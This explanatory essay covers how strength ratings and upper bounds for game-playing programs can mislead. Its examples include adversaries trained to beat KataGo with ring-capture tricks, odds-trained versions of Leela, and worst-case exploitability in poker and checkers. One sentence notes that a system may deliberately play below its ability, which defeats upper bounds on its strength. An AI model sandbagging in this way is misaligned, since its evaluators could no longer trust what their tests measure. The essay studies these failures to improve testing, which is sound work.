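| Arranged games | Winner's gain with two players | Top player's gain with a staircase | Players in the staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 470 | 580 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 670 | 1,350 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,070 | 7,300 | 39 |

A 400-point cap on the rating difference would let the two-player scheme raise the winner's rating much further. If K stayed at 20 and the cap applied at every level, each win would still add 1.6 points once the winner was 400 points ahead, and 1,000 wins would add about 1,700 points instead of 470.

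The players in this staircase of arranged games need no skill. The game ceiling limits what anyone can achieve on the board, but Elo's update rule sets no maximum, so the top rating can rise forever as the group arranges more games. The player at the bottom falls as far as the top player rises. A grandmaster there would have a rating thousands of points too low, which would make it badly wrong as an upper bound. Arranged results distort ratings within a closed group, so games against outsiders would quickly expose them.

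### What a plateau can mean

If a chess program's rating gains shrink to zero over successive versions, the program may be approaching perfect play. It may also be drawing more games, playing only opponents it already beats, or improving no faster than the other programs on the rating list.

An old program, unlike a human player, does not change, so testers can separate some of these possibilities by keeping an earlier version in the pool and matching it against the latest one. If the two draw nearly every game from normal openings but the new version scores 75 percent from unbalanced ones, the plateau came from the draws. If they remain level under many kinds of opening and with longer time limits, it is more likely that the program has stopped improving. Even then, both versions may share a weakness that neither exploits.

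Human players offer fewer chances to check. In September 2020 they gained free access to a much stronger version of Stockfish, which they could use to analyse their games and prepare openings. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* looked for an effect in 3.9 million tournament games. The median rating was 1951 before the pandemic and 1928 afterwards, which on its own suggests that nobody had improved.

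The share of draws, however, rose from about 24 percent to 28 percent. It rose by about the same amount when the same two players met again with the same colours, so a change in who was playing does not explain it. After the pandemic, players rated 2000 drew as often as players rated 2144 had before it, and players rated 1700 drew as often as players rated 1906 had.

Ratings did not reflect this change because two players who draw two games score one point each, the same as if each had won one. The data do not include the moves or show who used an engine, so the extra draws might have another cause, such as more cautious play. But even if players had improved by 150 or 200 points, their ratings could have stayed the same.

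Draws are too rare in Go to show how close players are to perfect play. To find out whether professionals had improved after neural-network programs arrived, researchers had to grade their moves with one of those programs. They found that the moves had improved. The method worked because the program was stronger than the players.

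## Strategies that the rated games never brought out

A program's results depend only on how it plays in the positions its games reach. If no opponent ever leads it into some part of the game, it could play that part perfectly or terribly and have the same rating.

Suppose programs A and B play the first ten moves of every game identically, and well enough to checkmate every available opponent by the tenth move. If a game went past the tenth move, A would play perfectly and B would pick legal moves at random. After 1,000 games each, both programs have 1,000 wins, so every rating system gives them the same rating.

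A few losses would not reveal the difference between A and B. If the observers had won 100 of the 1,000 games against each program, always by the tenth move, both programs would be rated 382 points above them, with a 95 percent upper limit of about 413. If a new opponent, rated 800 points above the observers, always reached the eleventh move in a position that perfect play can draw, Elo's formula would predict a score of about 8 percent for both programs. But A would score at least 50 percent, which would put it at least 800 points above the observers, and B would lose practically every game.

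The original games still support the modest reading of an upper bound. If two programs differ only in positions that come up in a fraction f of their games against certain opponents, their expected scores against those opponents differ by at most f, because they play identically in all the other games. If the programs differ only after the tenth move, and none of 1,000 games gets past that move, f is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. But f depends on the opponents, and it is 100 percent against the new opponent.

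Game-playing programs use the same network and the same search in every position, so their skill usually carries over from the positions in their games to similar ones. That is a reasonable basis for trusting a rating, but research on Go shows that it can fail badly.

### KataGo and the rings of stones

Wang and colleagues trained a program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position to see what it would do, but they did not look at its weights.

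KataGo learned by playing itself, while the adversary learned by playing the fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from a random network and trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and finally against versions that searched more.

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. Training the adversary took only 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers easily fixed the weakness by stopping KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

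They then trained a second adversary against the repaired version. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo typically estimates its winning chances at over 99 percent, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The next table gives the second adversary's results against KataGo without the repair.

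| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | no finite estimate |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 623 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 263 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 164 |

More search clearly helps KataGo against the adversary, but not enough to make it safe. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. At 10 million positions, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost most of its 50 games against the adversary. With so few games, the 95 percent confidence interval for the adversary's win rate is about 58 to 84 percent.

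Training the second adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics card, or about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary was still not good at Go, and human amateurs beat it.

People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

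Other players have since beaten several more Go programs in the same way, including ELF OpenGo. That program had won 20 straight games against professionals without revealing the weakness, because none of the professionals knew to play for a ring.

### An upper bound that fails for the adversary

An upper bound on the program's strength still holds despite KataGo's weakness, because a program that is weaker than expected is still below the bound. The adversary is a bigger problem for upper bounds.

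Suppose testers rate the adversary only against amateurs, and it loses all 100 games. With 95 percent confidence, it is at least 607 points weaker than the amateurs, and this bound is correct for games against them. Yet the adversary is 623 points ahead of KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. If the two gaps could be added, KataGo would be more than 1,200 points weaker than an amateur.

The adversary beats KataGo and a few similar programs with one trick, so it would be odd to call it a strong player. Its losses to amateurs correctly reflect its general skill at Go. But if the upper bound is meant to hold against every opponent, those games are not enough to set it, because nothing in them suggested that the program could defeat one of the strongest Go players in the world.

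### Three attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training it against the rings in December 2022. At first, 0.08 percent of its practice games started from positions where a ring was forming. The old adversary lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 graphics-card days, and it won 47 percent of its games against the same version searching 4,096 positions.

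Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | New adversary's method | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 512 | gift of two stones | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | ring | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | ring | 56% |
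| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | ring | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | ring | 42% |
| Different kind of network | 65,536 | ring | 78% |

The adversary in the first row used a new strategy, in which KataGo needlessly gave it two stones and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. Training this adversary took 6 percent as much computation as training KataGo. At 512 positions per move, KataGo was still well above the level of the best humans, which Tseng and colleagues estimated this version reaches at 64.

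The second defence was a simulated arms race. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained until it could beat the new KataGo or reached its computation limit. With moderate search, KataGo usually learned to beat the adversaries it had already played, but it kept losing to new ones. The adversary that won 81 percent of its games against the final version had never played the intermediate versions and used less than 5 percent of the final version's computation.

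The third defence replaced the network's architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, so it might fail to track a long ring. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly. The researchers trained one to professional strength, but the ring strategy worked against it too. Even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5 percent of its games when the transformer searched 512 positions per move.

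The rings look much alike to a human player, and none is much harder to defend against than another, but the programs had to learn each variation almost from scratch. Tseng and colleagues found that learning to defend against a known attack takes little computation, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually give full protection. In their arms race, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

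More recent work has found the same problem in other games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared ways of training agents for the fighting game Street Fighter. An agent trained only in single-player mode was easier to exploit than almost all the agents trained with two-player methods, but a newly trained exploiter eventually won more than half its games against agents from every method. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic could be closely matched against each other and still finish 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. That comparison used only one training run for each defence, so the exact difference may not be reliable.

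### Chess without a queen

Ordinary games can also fail to show what a program does well. In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, such as the queen. Two strong programs almost never play on from such a position, because the side without the queen would be hopelessly lost. Their ratings therefore contain very little information about how well they would play odds chess.

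Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that, like AlphaZero, learned chess by playing itself. Stockfish is reliably stronger than Leela in normal chess, but not when the two programs give odds to human opponents. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) reports that the versions of Leela trained for odds games do far better than any normal program against bots that imitate humans. He thinks they are also clearly better at giving odds to traditional programs, though by a smaller margin.

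One player rated about 2100 on the chess site Lichess beat Stockfish on the first try when it started without a rook. The same player needed more than 50 very fast games to beat Leela once when it started without a queen, a much larger handicap. With three minutes per side, the player could compete with Leela, so the short time limit explains part of the difference. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, a player rated about 1100 describes taking about 50 games to beat Stockfish when it started without a rook.

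The odds versions of Leela have played much stronger opponents. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an 18-game match at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) covers a tournament with long time limits and a collection of blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Kaufman describes two blitz matches against Nakamura.

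| Missing piece | Humans' time | Opponent | Leela's points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes | Lenderman | 15 | 3 |
| Knight | blitz | Nakamura | 14 | 2 |
| Rook | blitz | Nakamura | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Rook | mostly 3 minutes | top-50 grandmasters | 44.5 | 14.5 |
| Rook | 90 minutes | players averaging 2166 | 22 | 9 |

For comparison, the conventional program Komodo Dragon had scored 7 points out of 21 in three earlier knight-odds matches against grandmasters.

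Without its queen, Leela can still hold its own against masters in fast games. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025) cites a survey of games from March and April 2025, played with three minutes per side and two extra seconds per move. A player needed a Lichess blitz rating of about 2767 to break even when Leela had White, and about 2607 when Leela had Black.

The grandmaster Nikita Petrov had a Lichess blitz rating of 2900, so he should have won comfortably, judging by the survey. According to *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, he won 21 games as Black, drew 15 and lost 79. Those results put Leela 193 points ahead of him, at about 3093. The time limits might explain some of the difference from the survey, but it is still a reason not to give the program a single rating, even at one handicap.

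These scores may overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller advantage, while people who keep losing keep playing. Many also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than they would against a human. The results from Jerusalem, where there was prize money, and from the organised matches are more reliable than those from the casual games.

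### Playing for the opponent's mistakes

A conventional chess program assumes that its opponent will find the best reply. If m is a move and r is a reply, it values the move as

value(m) = the lowest value(m, r) over all replies r

A program fitted to an opponent instead averages over the replies that this opponent is likely to choose. If P(r) is the chance of each reply, then

value(m) = the sum of P(r) × value(m, r) over all replies r

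Suppose a program is a queen down and can choose between two moves. Each loses to the best reply but leads to an even game, worth half a point, if the opponent misses that reply.

| Move | Chance that the human finds the best reply | Value assuming the best reply | Expected score against the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet defence | 98% | 0 | 0.01 |
| Complicated attack | 60% | 0 | 0.20 |

The conventional program has no reason to prefer the attack, and might even choose the quiet defence because it delays checkmate. The fitted program attacks and scores 20 percent instead of 1 percent. By Elo's formula, a 20 percent score puts a program 241 points behind its opponent and a 1 percent score puts it 798 behind, so choosing the attack gains 557 rating points against that human, though it gains nothing against a perfect opponent.

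To produce this behaviour, Leela's developers took a version of Leela adjusted to avoid simplifying the game and had it play knight-odds games against a program that imitates strong humans. They then trained a new network on those games. The program imitated a master for queen odds and a grandmaster for smaller odds. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* therefore describes the resulting programs as optimised against strong humans and weak engines.

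Some of what the odds programs learned would help against any opponent. They avoid even exchanges, because being behind by 9 pieces to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. They also keep the position complicated until the human overlooks something. In the Jerusalem games at rook odds, no player whose accuracy was below 97 percent, as measured by Stockfish, beat Leela, and some players lost with accuracies of 90 to 92 percent.

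Ordinary Leela did not show this skill when it simply started with a piece missing. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the normal networks played worse and worse as more pieces were removed. When they started without bishops, they neglected weak pawns as if the bishops were still there. A tester could have set a correct upper bound on those networks by trying them at large odds, but it would have given little information about what the same program could do after some extra training.

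Even the trained versions may be far from the limit. They learned from an imitation of many humans at once, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that a program could study one person's past games and prepare for their likely mistakes. The existing results don't show how much this would improve its play.

Poker is a cleaner example of how the choice of opponents can hide such a skill. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trained an agent to take advantage of poor players in two simplified forms of poker, while keeping it close to even against a computed equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. There was little to win against very cautious players, so the agent did about as well against them as the agents it was compared with. Testing it only against cautious players would have missed the skill it was trained for.

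A system may also deliberately play below its ability, in which case its results still give a lower bound on its strength but not an upper bound.

### Handicaps as a way of measuring strength

Odds chess seems to solve the problem of weak observers. If an observer loses every normal game, a tester can remove some of the program's pieces until the games are close, then add the value of the handicap to the program's performance rating.

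It is hard to decide how many rating points the handicap is worth. Leela's developers estimate that each point of material is worth about 70 rating points, and they count a rook as 4.6 points, which makes it worth about 322 rating points. At rook odds, Leela had a performance rating of 2321 in the long Jerusalem games and 2909 in blitz against the top grandmasters. Adding 322 gives 2643 and 3231. The first figure would make Leela weaker than many grandmasters, although people stopped being a match for the best programs about 20 years ago. The conversion, which the developers intended for comparing one handicap with another, therefore can't be extended to normal chess.

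The method can also rank programs in the wrong order. Leela does better than Stockfish in odds games against humans, so a tester using only those games would conclude that Leela is also stronger in normal chess. Odds games provide information about how well a program recovers from a bad position, but that ability can be very different from its strength from the usual starting position.

Weaker opponents may introduce another error. In Jerusalem, Leela's performance rating was 2417 against titled players and 2321 overall. These figures imply a rating of about 2210 against untitled players, though from only 14 games. The developers say this pattern is normal for the odds programs. Leela plays as if its opponent were good enough to score 50 percent, so it often accepts an early draw by repetition when the human has started well. Weaker players are happy to take the draw, while stronger ones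 keep playing and often lose.

Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur rated 2082 on Lichess, posted three blitz games against Leela in the thread about Nakamura's matches. Leela started each game without a rook, and Restrepo drew all three by locking the pawns together and moving his pieces back and forth. If he could do that every time, 100 games would seem to show that Leela at rook odds is no stronger than a 2082-rated player, even though it had just beaten Nakamura 9.5 to 4.5 with the same handicap.

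The program's results can also change as people learn how to play against it. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize for the first strong player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive games when it gave up its queen in return for a knight. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong managed it. He lost more games than he won on his first day but finished with a total score of 20 to 14, and he credited earlier practice against the queen-odds version. Leela's performance rating on Lichess's blitz scale was about 2860 at the slightly slower speed and more than 100 points higher at the faster speeds, though most of the slower games came after people had gained experience.

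### Looking for what the games missed

Testers can vary the opponents, start games from unusual positions, use several kinds of handicap and train programs specifically to beat the system. These methods are much better than collecting more games with the same opponents, and any of them could have distinguished A from B in the example with the ten moves. The simplest test would be to start both programs at move eleven.

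Playing many different people did not expose KataGo's weakness involving the rings. Amateurs and professionals had played and studied with the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their trained adversary, which found it in a few months.

Starting positions are easier to vary than opponents, but someone has to choose them. Wu could add positions with rings to KataGo's training only after the adversary had revealed the problem, and later adversaries found rings that his positions did not cover. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that automatically searches for a wide variety of situations in which an agent does badly. Because it doesn't train a new opponent each time, testers can examine many more situations, but they still have to decide which kinds to search.

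Another way to reach new positions is to change how the program searches. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a search method for odds chess that favours positions where an imperfect opponent is likely to go wrong. The paper suggests that ordinary search explores only a small part of the positions that chess games could reach, and that training on the others might make programs harder to exploit. So far this is a proposal, and evidence from Go suggests that training a program on some of the positions it has missed will not necessarily prepare it for the rest.

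A trained exploiter is good evidence of a weakness when it wins, but its failure can be misleading. One adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained against the version of KataGo from their arms race won only 4 percent of its games once KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and further training did not help. Another adversary also failed against high search. But the final adversary from the arms race won 42 percent of its games against the same KataGo at 65,536 positions per move. A tester who had seen only the first two attempts might have wrongly concluded that enough search made the defence work.

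Exploiters also look for a system's weaknesses, while someone who wants an upper bound has to look for its strengths. Even if the testers in the earlier example had trained a hundred programs that easily beat the KataGo adversary, they would have discovered its unusual strength only by letting it play KataGo or a similar program. Testers therefore have to try opponents that the system might unexpectedly beat, and train it against them to see how much it improves, as Leela's developers did for odds chess.

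Testers can check only a tiny fraction of Go's roughly 10^172 possible positions, so they have to assume that the system plays the others in much the same way. If 3,000 varied games contain no surprises, the testers can be 95 percent confident that surprises happen in fewer than one in 1,000 games of that kind. But an opponent who knows how to cause a surprise can do it in nearly every game.

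## Bounds from the observer's own worst case

Nobody can test a program against every opponent, but a proof about the observer can cover all opponents at once. Suppose the observer plays a fixed strategy, and v is its worst-case score, the average it keeps against whichever strategy does best against it. Then nobody can average more than 1 − v against it, and Elo's formula turns this into a limit on the rating gap:

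D ≤ 400 × log10((1 − v)/v)

This is the same formula that limits a program's lead over a weaker opponent, with v in place of the observer's score against that one program. No player can be more than 191 points above the observer if v is 0.25, 798 points if v is 0.01, or 1,200 points if v is 0.001. If the observer always gets half the points when colours alternate, no player is above it.

The limit doesn't depend on games against the program in question or on rating gaps adding up. It holds even for a program trained solely to beat this observer, because v accounts for the most damaging strategy.

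However, the limit applies only to games against the observer. Suppose an observer that draws with everyone shares a pool with two programs, X and Y, and X takes 99 percent of the points from Y. If all three play each other equally often, the best-fitting Elo ratings put X 128 points above the observer, although the limit for games between X and the observer is zero. With many programs like Y in the pool, the fitted gap between X and the observer would approach 800 points.

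### Top-class players

Regan uses a limit of this kind to estimate the rating of perfect play in chess. In *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday*, he calls a strategy "top-class" if its expected score is at least 0.25 against every opposing strategy. A program could meet this standard by drawing half its games and losing the rest.

Regan thinks it plausible that the best current chess programs, if someone randomises their play a little, are top-class on ordinary hardware with two hours per side and 30 extra seconds per move. Stockfish 17 would then score at least 25 percent against "God", by which Regan means any possible player. This is a stronger claim than scoring 25 percent against a perfect player, because the player best suited to beating Stockfish might beat it more often than a perfect player would.

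If Regan's conjecture holds, no player can be more than 191 points above Stockfish 17 in direct play. Regan rounds this to 200 and concludes that no player can have a rating above the 3800s. That conclusion also assumes additivity. Without it, a program that drew half its games with Stockfish and won the rest might be rated more than 191 points above Stockfish in a pool of players it beat more easily than Stockfish did. His range of 3500 to 4000 for perfect play is a reasonable estimate if the conjecture holds, but the conjecture alone doesn't prove it.

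The condition about randomness matters because a deterministic program always makes the same move in the same situation. An opponent who finds one way to beat it as White and one as Black can repeat those two games forever. The program's worst-case score is then zero, even if it wins or draws every other game. If chess is a draw with best play, a deterministic program's worst result with each colour is a draw or a loss, so its worst-case score must be 0, 0.25 or 0.5. It can be top-class only if it is unbeatable with at least one colour.

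Rock, paper, scissors is a simple example of how randomness helps. A player who always chooses rock scores nothing against an opponent who always chooses paper, but a player who chooses at random averages half a point against anyone.

Suppose a chess program has 100 slightly different versions and secretly picks one at random before each game. An opponent prepares a way of playing that beats 30 versions and draws with the other 70. The program still scores 35 percent of the points, so this opponent doesn't prevent it from being top-class. To prevent that, the opponent would have to beat more than half of the versions with the same preparation. Randomness gives little protection against a mistake that nearly all the versions share, such as KataGo's weakness with rings.

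Nobody has proved that any chess engine is top-class. The high draw rate in correspondence chess is some evidence that some engine is, since a player who drew 95 percent of games and lost the others would still score 47.5 percent. But correspondence players don't usually have an exact copy of their opponent to practise against, and the best response to Stockfish would make full use of one.

### Calculating a worst case

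*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) defines a strategy's exploitability as the value of the game, which a perfect player can guarantee, minus what the strategy gets against its best response. When chess players alternate colours, a perfect player can guarantee half a point per game, so a chess program that averages v points per game against its best response has an exploitability of 0.5 − v. A top-class program has an exploitability of at most 0.25.

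Calculating the best response to a fixed strategy is easier than solving the game, because only one player still has choices to make. The calculation starts from the end of the game and works backwards:

1. At each finished game, record the opponent's result.
2. Where it is the observer's turn, average the values of its possible moves, weighted by how often it plays each one.
3. Where it is the opponent's turn, take the highest value.

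The value at the starting position is the most any opponent can average against the observer. In poker, the opponent can't see the observer's cards, so it has to choose the same action for every hand the observer might hold. The calculation weights each hand by how likely the observer would have been to play it this way so far.

Johanson and colleagues did this for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with two players and fixed bet sizes. The game has about 9 × 10^17 states, and visiting all of them would take ten years at three billion states per second. The researchers handled all of a player's possible private hands together in one pass through the public cards and bets. They also treated equivalent suits as the same and divided the work into 24,570 independent parts. With 72 processors, the calculation took just over a day.

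Researchers calculated best responses to programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. A program's best response is the strategy that wins the most against it. Results are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. In matches against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, Hyperborean lost 3 and PULPO lost 9. Against their best responses, Hyperborean would lose 135, PULPO 399 and Rockhopper 300. A player who folded every hand would lose 750.

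PULPO was nearly three times as exploitable as Hyperborean, yet it won the part of the competition that rewarded taking the most chips from the other entrants. Johanson and colleagues doubt that an adversary could win as much as calculated without knowing the program's complete strategy in advance. Exploitability therefore predicts tournament results poorly, but a limit that must hold against every opponent has to include those who know the strategy.

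### A lifetime of poker

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) describes a program, later named Cepheus, that came extremely close to perfect play in the same game. The program learned by playing against itself. At each decision, it tracked its regret for each action, meaning how much better it would have done by choosing that action, and then chose actions with positive regret more often. After 1,579 passes through the game, which took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers, the researchers calculated the best response to the program's strategy, which would win an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand against it.

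With a $10 big blind, this is about one cent per hand. A casino could let Cepheus play for the house and know that no customer, however skilled, would win more than that on average. The customer and Cepheus would have to take turns as dealer, since Bowling and colleagues proved that the dealer's seat is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

Luck would hide such a small disadvantage for decades. Bowling and colleagues imagine someone who plays the best response perfectly for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour and 12 hours a day, or about 61 million hands in total. The player would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, but the standard deviation from luck would be about 39,000, so the player would have a 6 percent chance of being behind at the end. At the same pace, the player would need about 79 years to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead, compared with about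 18 hours against the Hyperborean program from 2010.

This is why Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". A weak solution gives a strategy that achieves the value of the game from its normal starting position, and Cepheus falls short of that value by too little for a lifetime of play to detect reliably.

Even a match against Cepheus doesn't show how much another program could lose in the worst case. An extended version of *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) compares how much each of several older programs lost to Cepheus with how much it would lose to the best response to it. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the losses to Cepheus have margins of error of about 2.5.

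| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to best response |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 267 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 10.8 | 135 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37 |
| Cepheus | 0 | 1 |

The 2009 version of Hyperborean seems to have done slightly better against Cepheus than the 2008 version, but it was 65 percent more exploitable. CFR-BR and the 2011 version of Hyperborean had nearly the same results against Cepheus, although one was almost three times as exploitable as the other. Cepheus plays almost perfectly, but it doesn't look for its opponents' particular mistakes.

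The limit for Cepheus is also measured in chips rather than matches. A player who is a few big blinds ahead before the last hand could fold it, giving up a few chips to make sure of winning the match. The best strategy for winning matches is therefore different from the best strategy for winning chips, and the 0.986 figure doesn't limit how many matches an opponent could win against Cepheus.

### Proofs for checkers and chess endings

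For checkers, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, found a strategy that gets at least a draw against any opponent, with either colour. An observer that follows it has a worst-case score v of exactly 0.5, so no player can be above that observer.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, far too many to examine one by one. But to prove that one player can always draw, the researchers only had to find one good move for that player in each position and show that it worked against every legal reply. They could leave out any position that the player's chosen moves avoided. They searched roughly 10^14 positions to complete the proof.

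They worked from both ends of the game. They calculated the result of perfect play for positions with one piece, used those results to do the same for positions with two, and continued up to ten. This produced a database of 39 trillion positions. They then searched forward from the opening until they reached positions in the database. Checkers players must capture when they can, so pieces leave the board quickly.

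The project began in 1989, and such a long computation could contain an error. Schaeffer and colleagues checked all the results for consistency, and they argue that a single mistake deep in the search would be very unlikely to change the final result. Parts of the work have also been independently verified.

No record of games could provide the same guarantee. Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest checkers player who ever lived, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. But he did sometimes make losing mistakes, and his results against the opponents he happened to play don't show what he would have scored against one who knew how to induce those mistakes.

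Chess has the same kind of guarantee only in endings covered by the seven-piece tables, which programmers calculated by working backwards, as in checkers. A player who looks up every move in the tables can never lose from a drawn position, so their worst-case score from there is at least half a point.

The tables could also limit how badly an ordinary engine could do in very small endings. If the engine's move depends only on the current position, a tester could give it every drawn position in an ending with four particular pieces and check its moves against the tables. If it never made a losing move, no opponent could beat it from any of those positions. Four distinct pieces can stand on the board in at most 15.2 million ways, so at 100 moves per second the test would take less than two days. With seven pieces, there are up to 3.1 trillion arrangements, and the test could take almost a thousand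 years.

Knowing the result of perfect play isn't enough to produce such an observer. On large Hex boards, for example, theorists have proved that the first player can always win, but nobody knows how.

### When nobody can calculate the best response

In no-limit hold'em, players choose how much to bet, so the game can have more than 10^160 decision points, compared with about 10^14 in the limit version. This makes it infeasible to calculate an exact best response. A tester can still look for an exploiter, but its winnings give only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and an upper bound is needed.

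The best response does at least as well against the observer as any exploiter the tester finds. If an exploiter scores 90 percent against the observer, then the observer's worst-case score, v, is at most 0.1, and at least one player is 382 or more rating points above the observer. To set an upper bound on all players, the tester needs a lower bound on v. More searching can never provide one, because it can only lower the estimate of v.

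*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) describes a simple exploiter that is very good at exposing weaknesses in poker programs. It has access to its opponent's strategy, so it can use the opponent's actions so far to calculate the probability that the opponent holds each of the 1,326 possible private hands. It then makes whichever bet would win the most if nobody bet again, allowing for the chance that the opponent folds. Because the exploiter makes only legal poker moves, it can't win more than the best response would.

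The top three programs in the 2016 competition finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another. Lisý and Bowling tested two of them, along with several older programs, and found that the programs could lose several big blinds per hand in the worst case. Every program's worst case was far worse than always folding immediately, which loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand.

Their test of a much simpler player shows what can happen when an exploiter fails. This player always calls, whatever its cards. Each player starts a hand with 200 big blinds, and the best response waits until all the cards are out, then bets everything if it is more likely than not to win. It makes this bet on half of its hands, winning three quarters of the bets and losing a quarter, so its average profit is

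0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand

The exploiter's winnings depend on which bets the researchers let it consider.

| Opponent of the always-call player | Big blinds won per hand |
|---|---|
| Exploiter that can only fold or call | 0 |
| Exploiter that can also bet the pot or everything, in all four rounds | 34 |
| The same exploiter, betting only in the last two rounds | 49 |
| Best response | about 50 |

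With only folding and calling available, the exploiter won nothing from the always-call player, whose worst-case loss was about 67 times that of a player who always folds. A test limited to those two actions might therefore have made the always-call player seem unexploitable. The exploiter that could bet in every round did worse than the one that had to wait, because it bet everything as soon as it was the favourite and sometimes lost when later cards came. Giving an exploiter more options therefore doesn't guarantee it will get closer to the best response.

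The tester can find an upper limit on the worst-case loss by imagining an opponent that sees all the cards, including those still to come. Against the always-call player, this opponent would bet everything on the half of its hands that were going to win and fold the rest, for a profit of just under 100 big blinds per hand. No legal opponent can do better, so the true worst-case loss must be below 100. This limit is twice the exact value. In a more complicated game, an opponent with that much information might win so much that the limit would be useless.

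### What an unbeatable observer doesn't reveal

Noughts and crosses has a complete solution simple enough for a child to learn. An observer who has learned the solution never loses, so the observer's worst-case score is half a point per game and no player can be rated above the observer. This is the best possible upper bound.

The tester could have written down the same limit before meeting any of them, because it follows from the rules and the observer's strategy. It therefore gives no information about the opponent's other abilities. Even a long series of draws would show only that the opponent avoided losing at noughts and crosses against this observer. The grandmaster, the supercomputer and a child who had learned the solution could all produce that series.

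An unbeatable observer might not be good at beating weak players. Schaeffer and colleagues note that their checkers proof doesn't necessarily show how to win after an opponent makes a losing mistake. But Cepheus does beat people. Bowling and colleagues ranked the visitors to its website who had played at least 500 hands, and Cepheus won 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the top fifth. No one could have predicted that figure from its exploitability, which measures only how much Cepheus can lose.

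A small change to the rules can remove the guarantee. If Cepheus played no-limit hold'em, its opponents could make bets it has no strategy for. Someone who could only break even against it at limit hold'em might be the best no-limit player in the world.

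## Language models rated by playing games

Cepheus follows a fixed strategy that its developers could check in full. Nobody can check a language model this way, because it produces its moves as text and may answer the same position differently each time. Testers have to let it play, using a harness that shows the model the position, extracts a move from its reply and determines what happens when the reply makes no sense.

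In *LLM CHESS*, released in December 2025, the model normally plays Black. On each turn it can ask for a diagram of the board in text symbols, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move by naming two squares, as in "e7e5". It gets no record of earlier moves. It has up to ten exchanges to choose a move, with three attempts at each. A model that uses them up loses the game, however good its position. The game is a draw after 100 moves by each side.

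Other harnesses are stricter. *Mixture of Masters*, which tests small models trained only on chess games, gives them the moves so far in ordinary chess notation and ends the game at the first illegal move.

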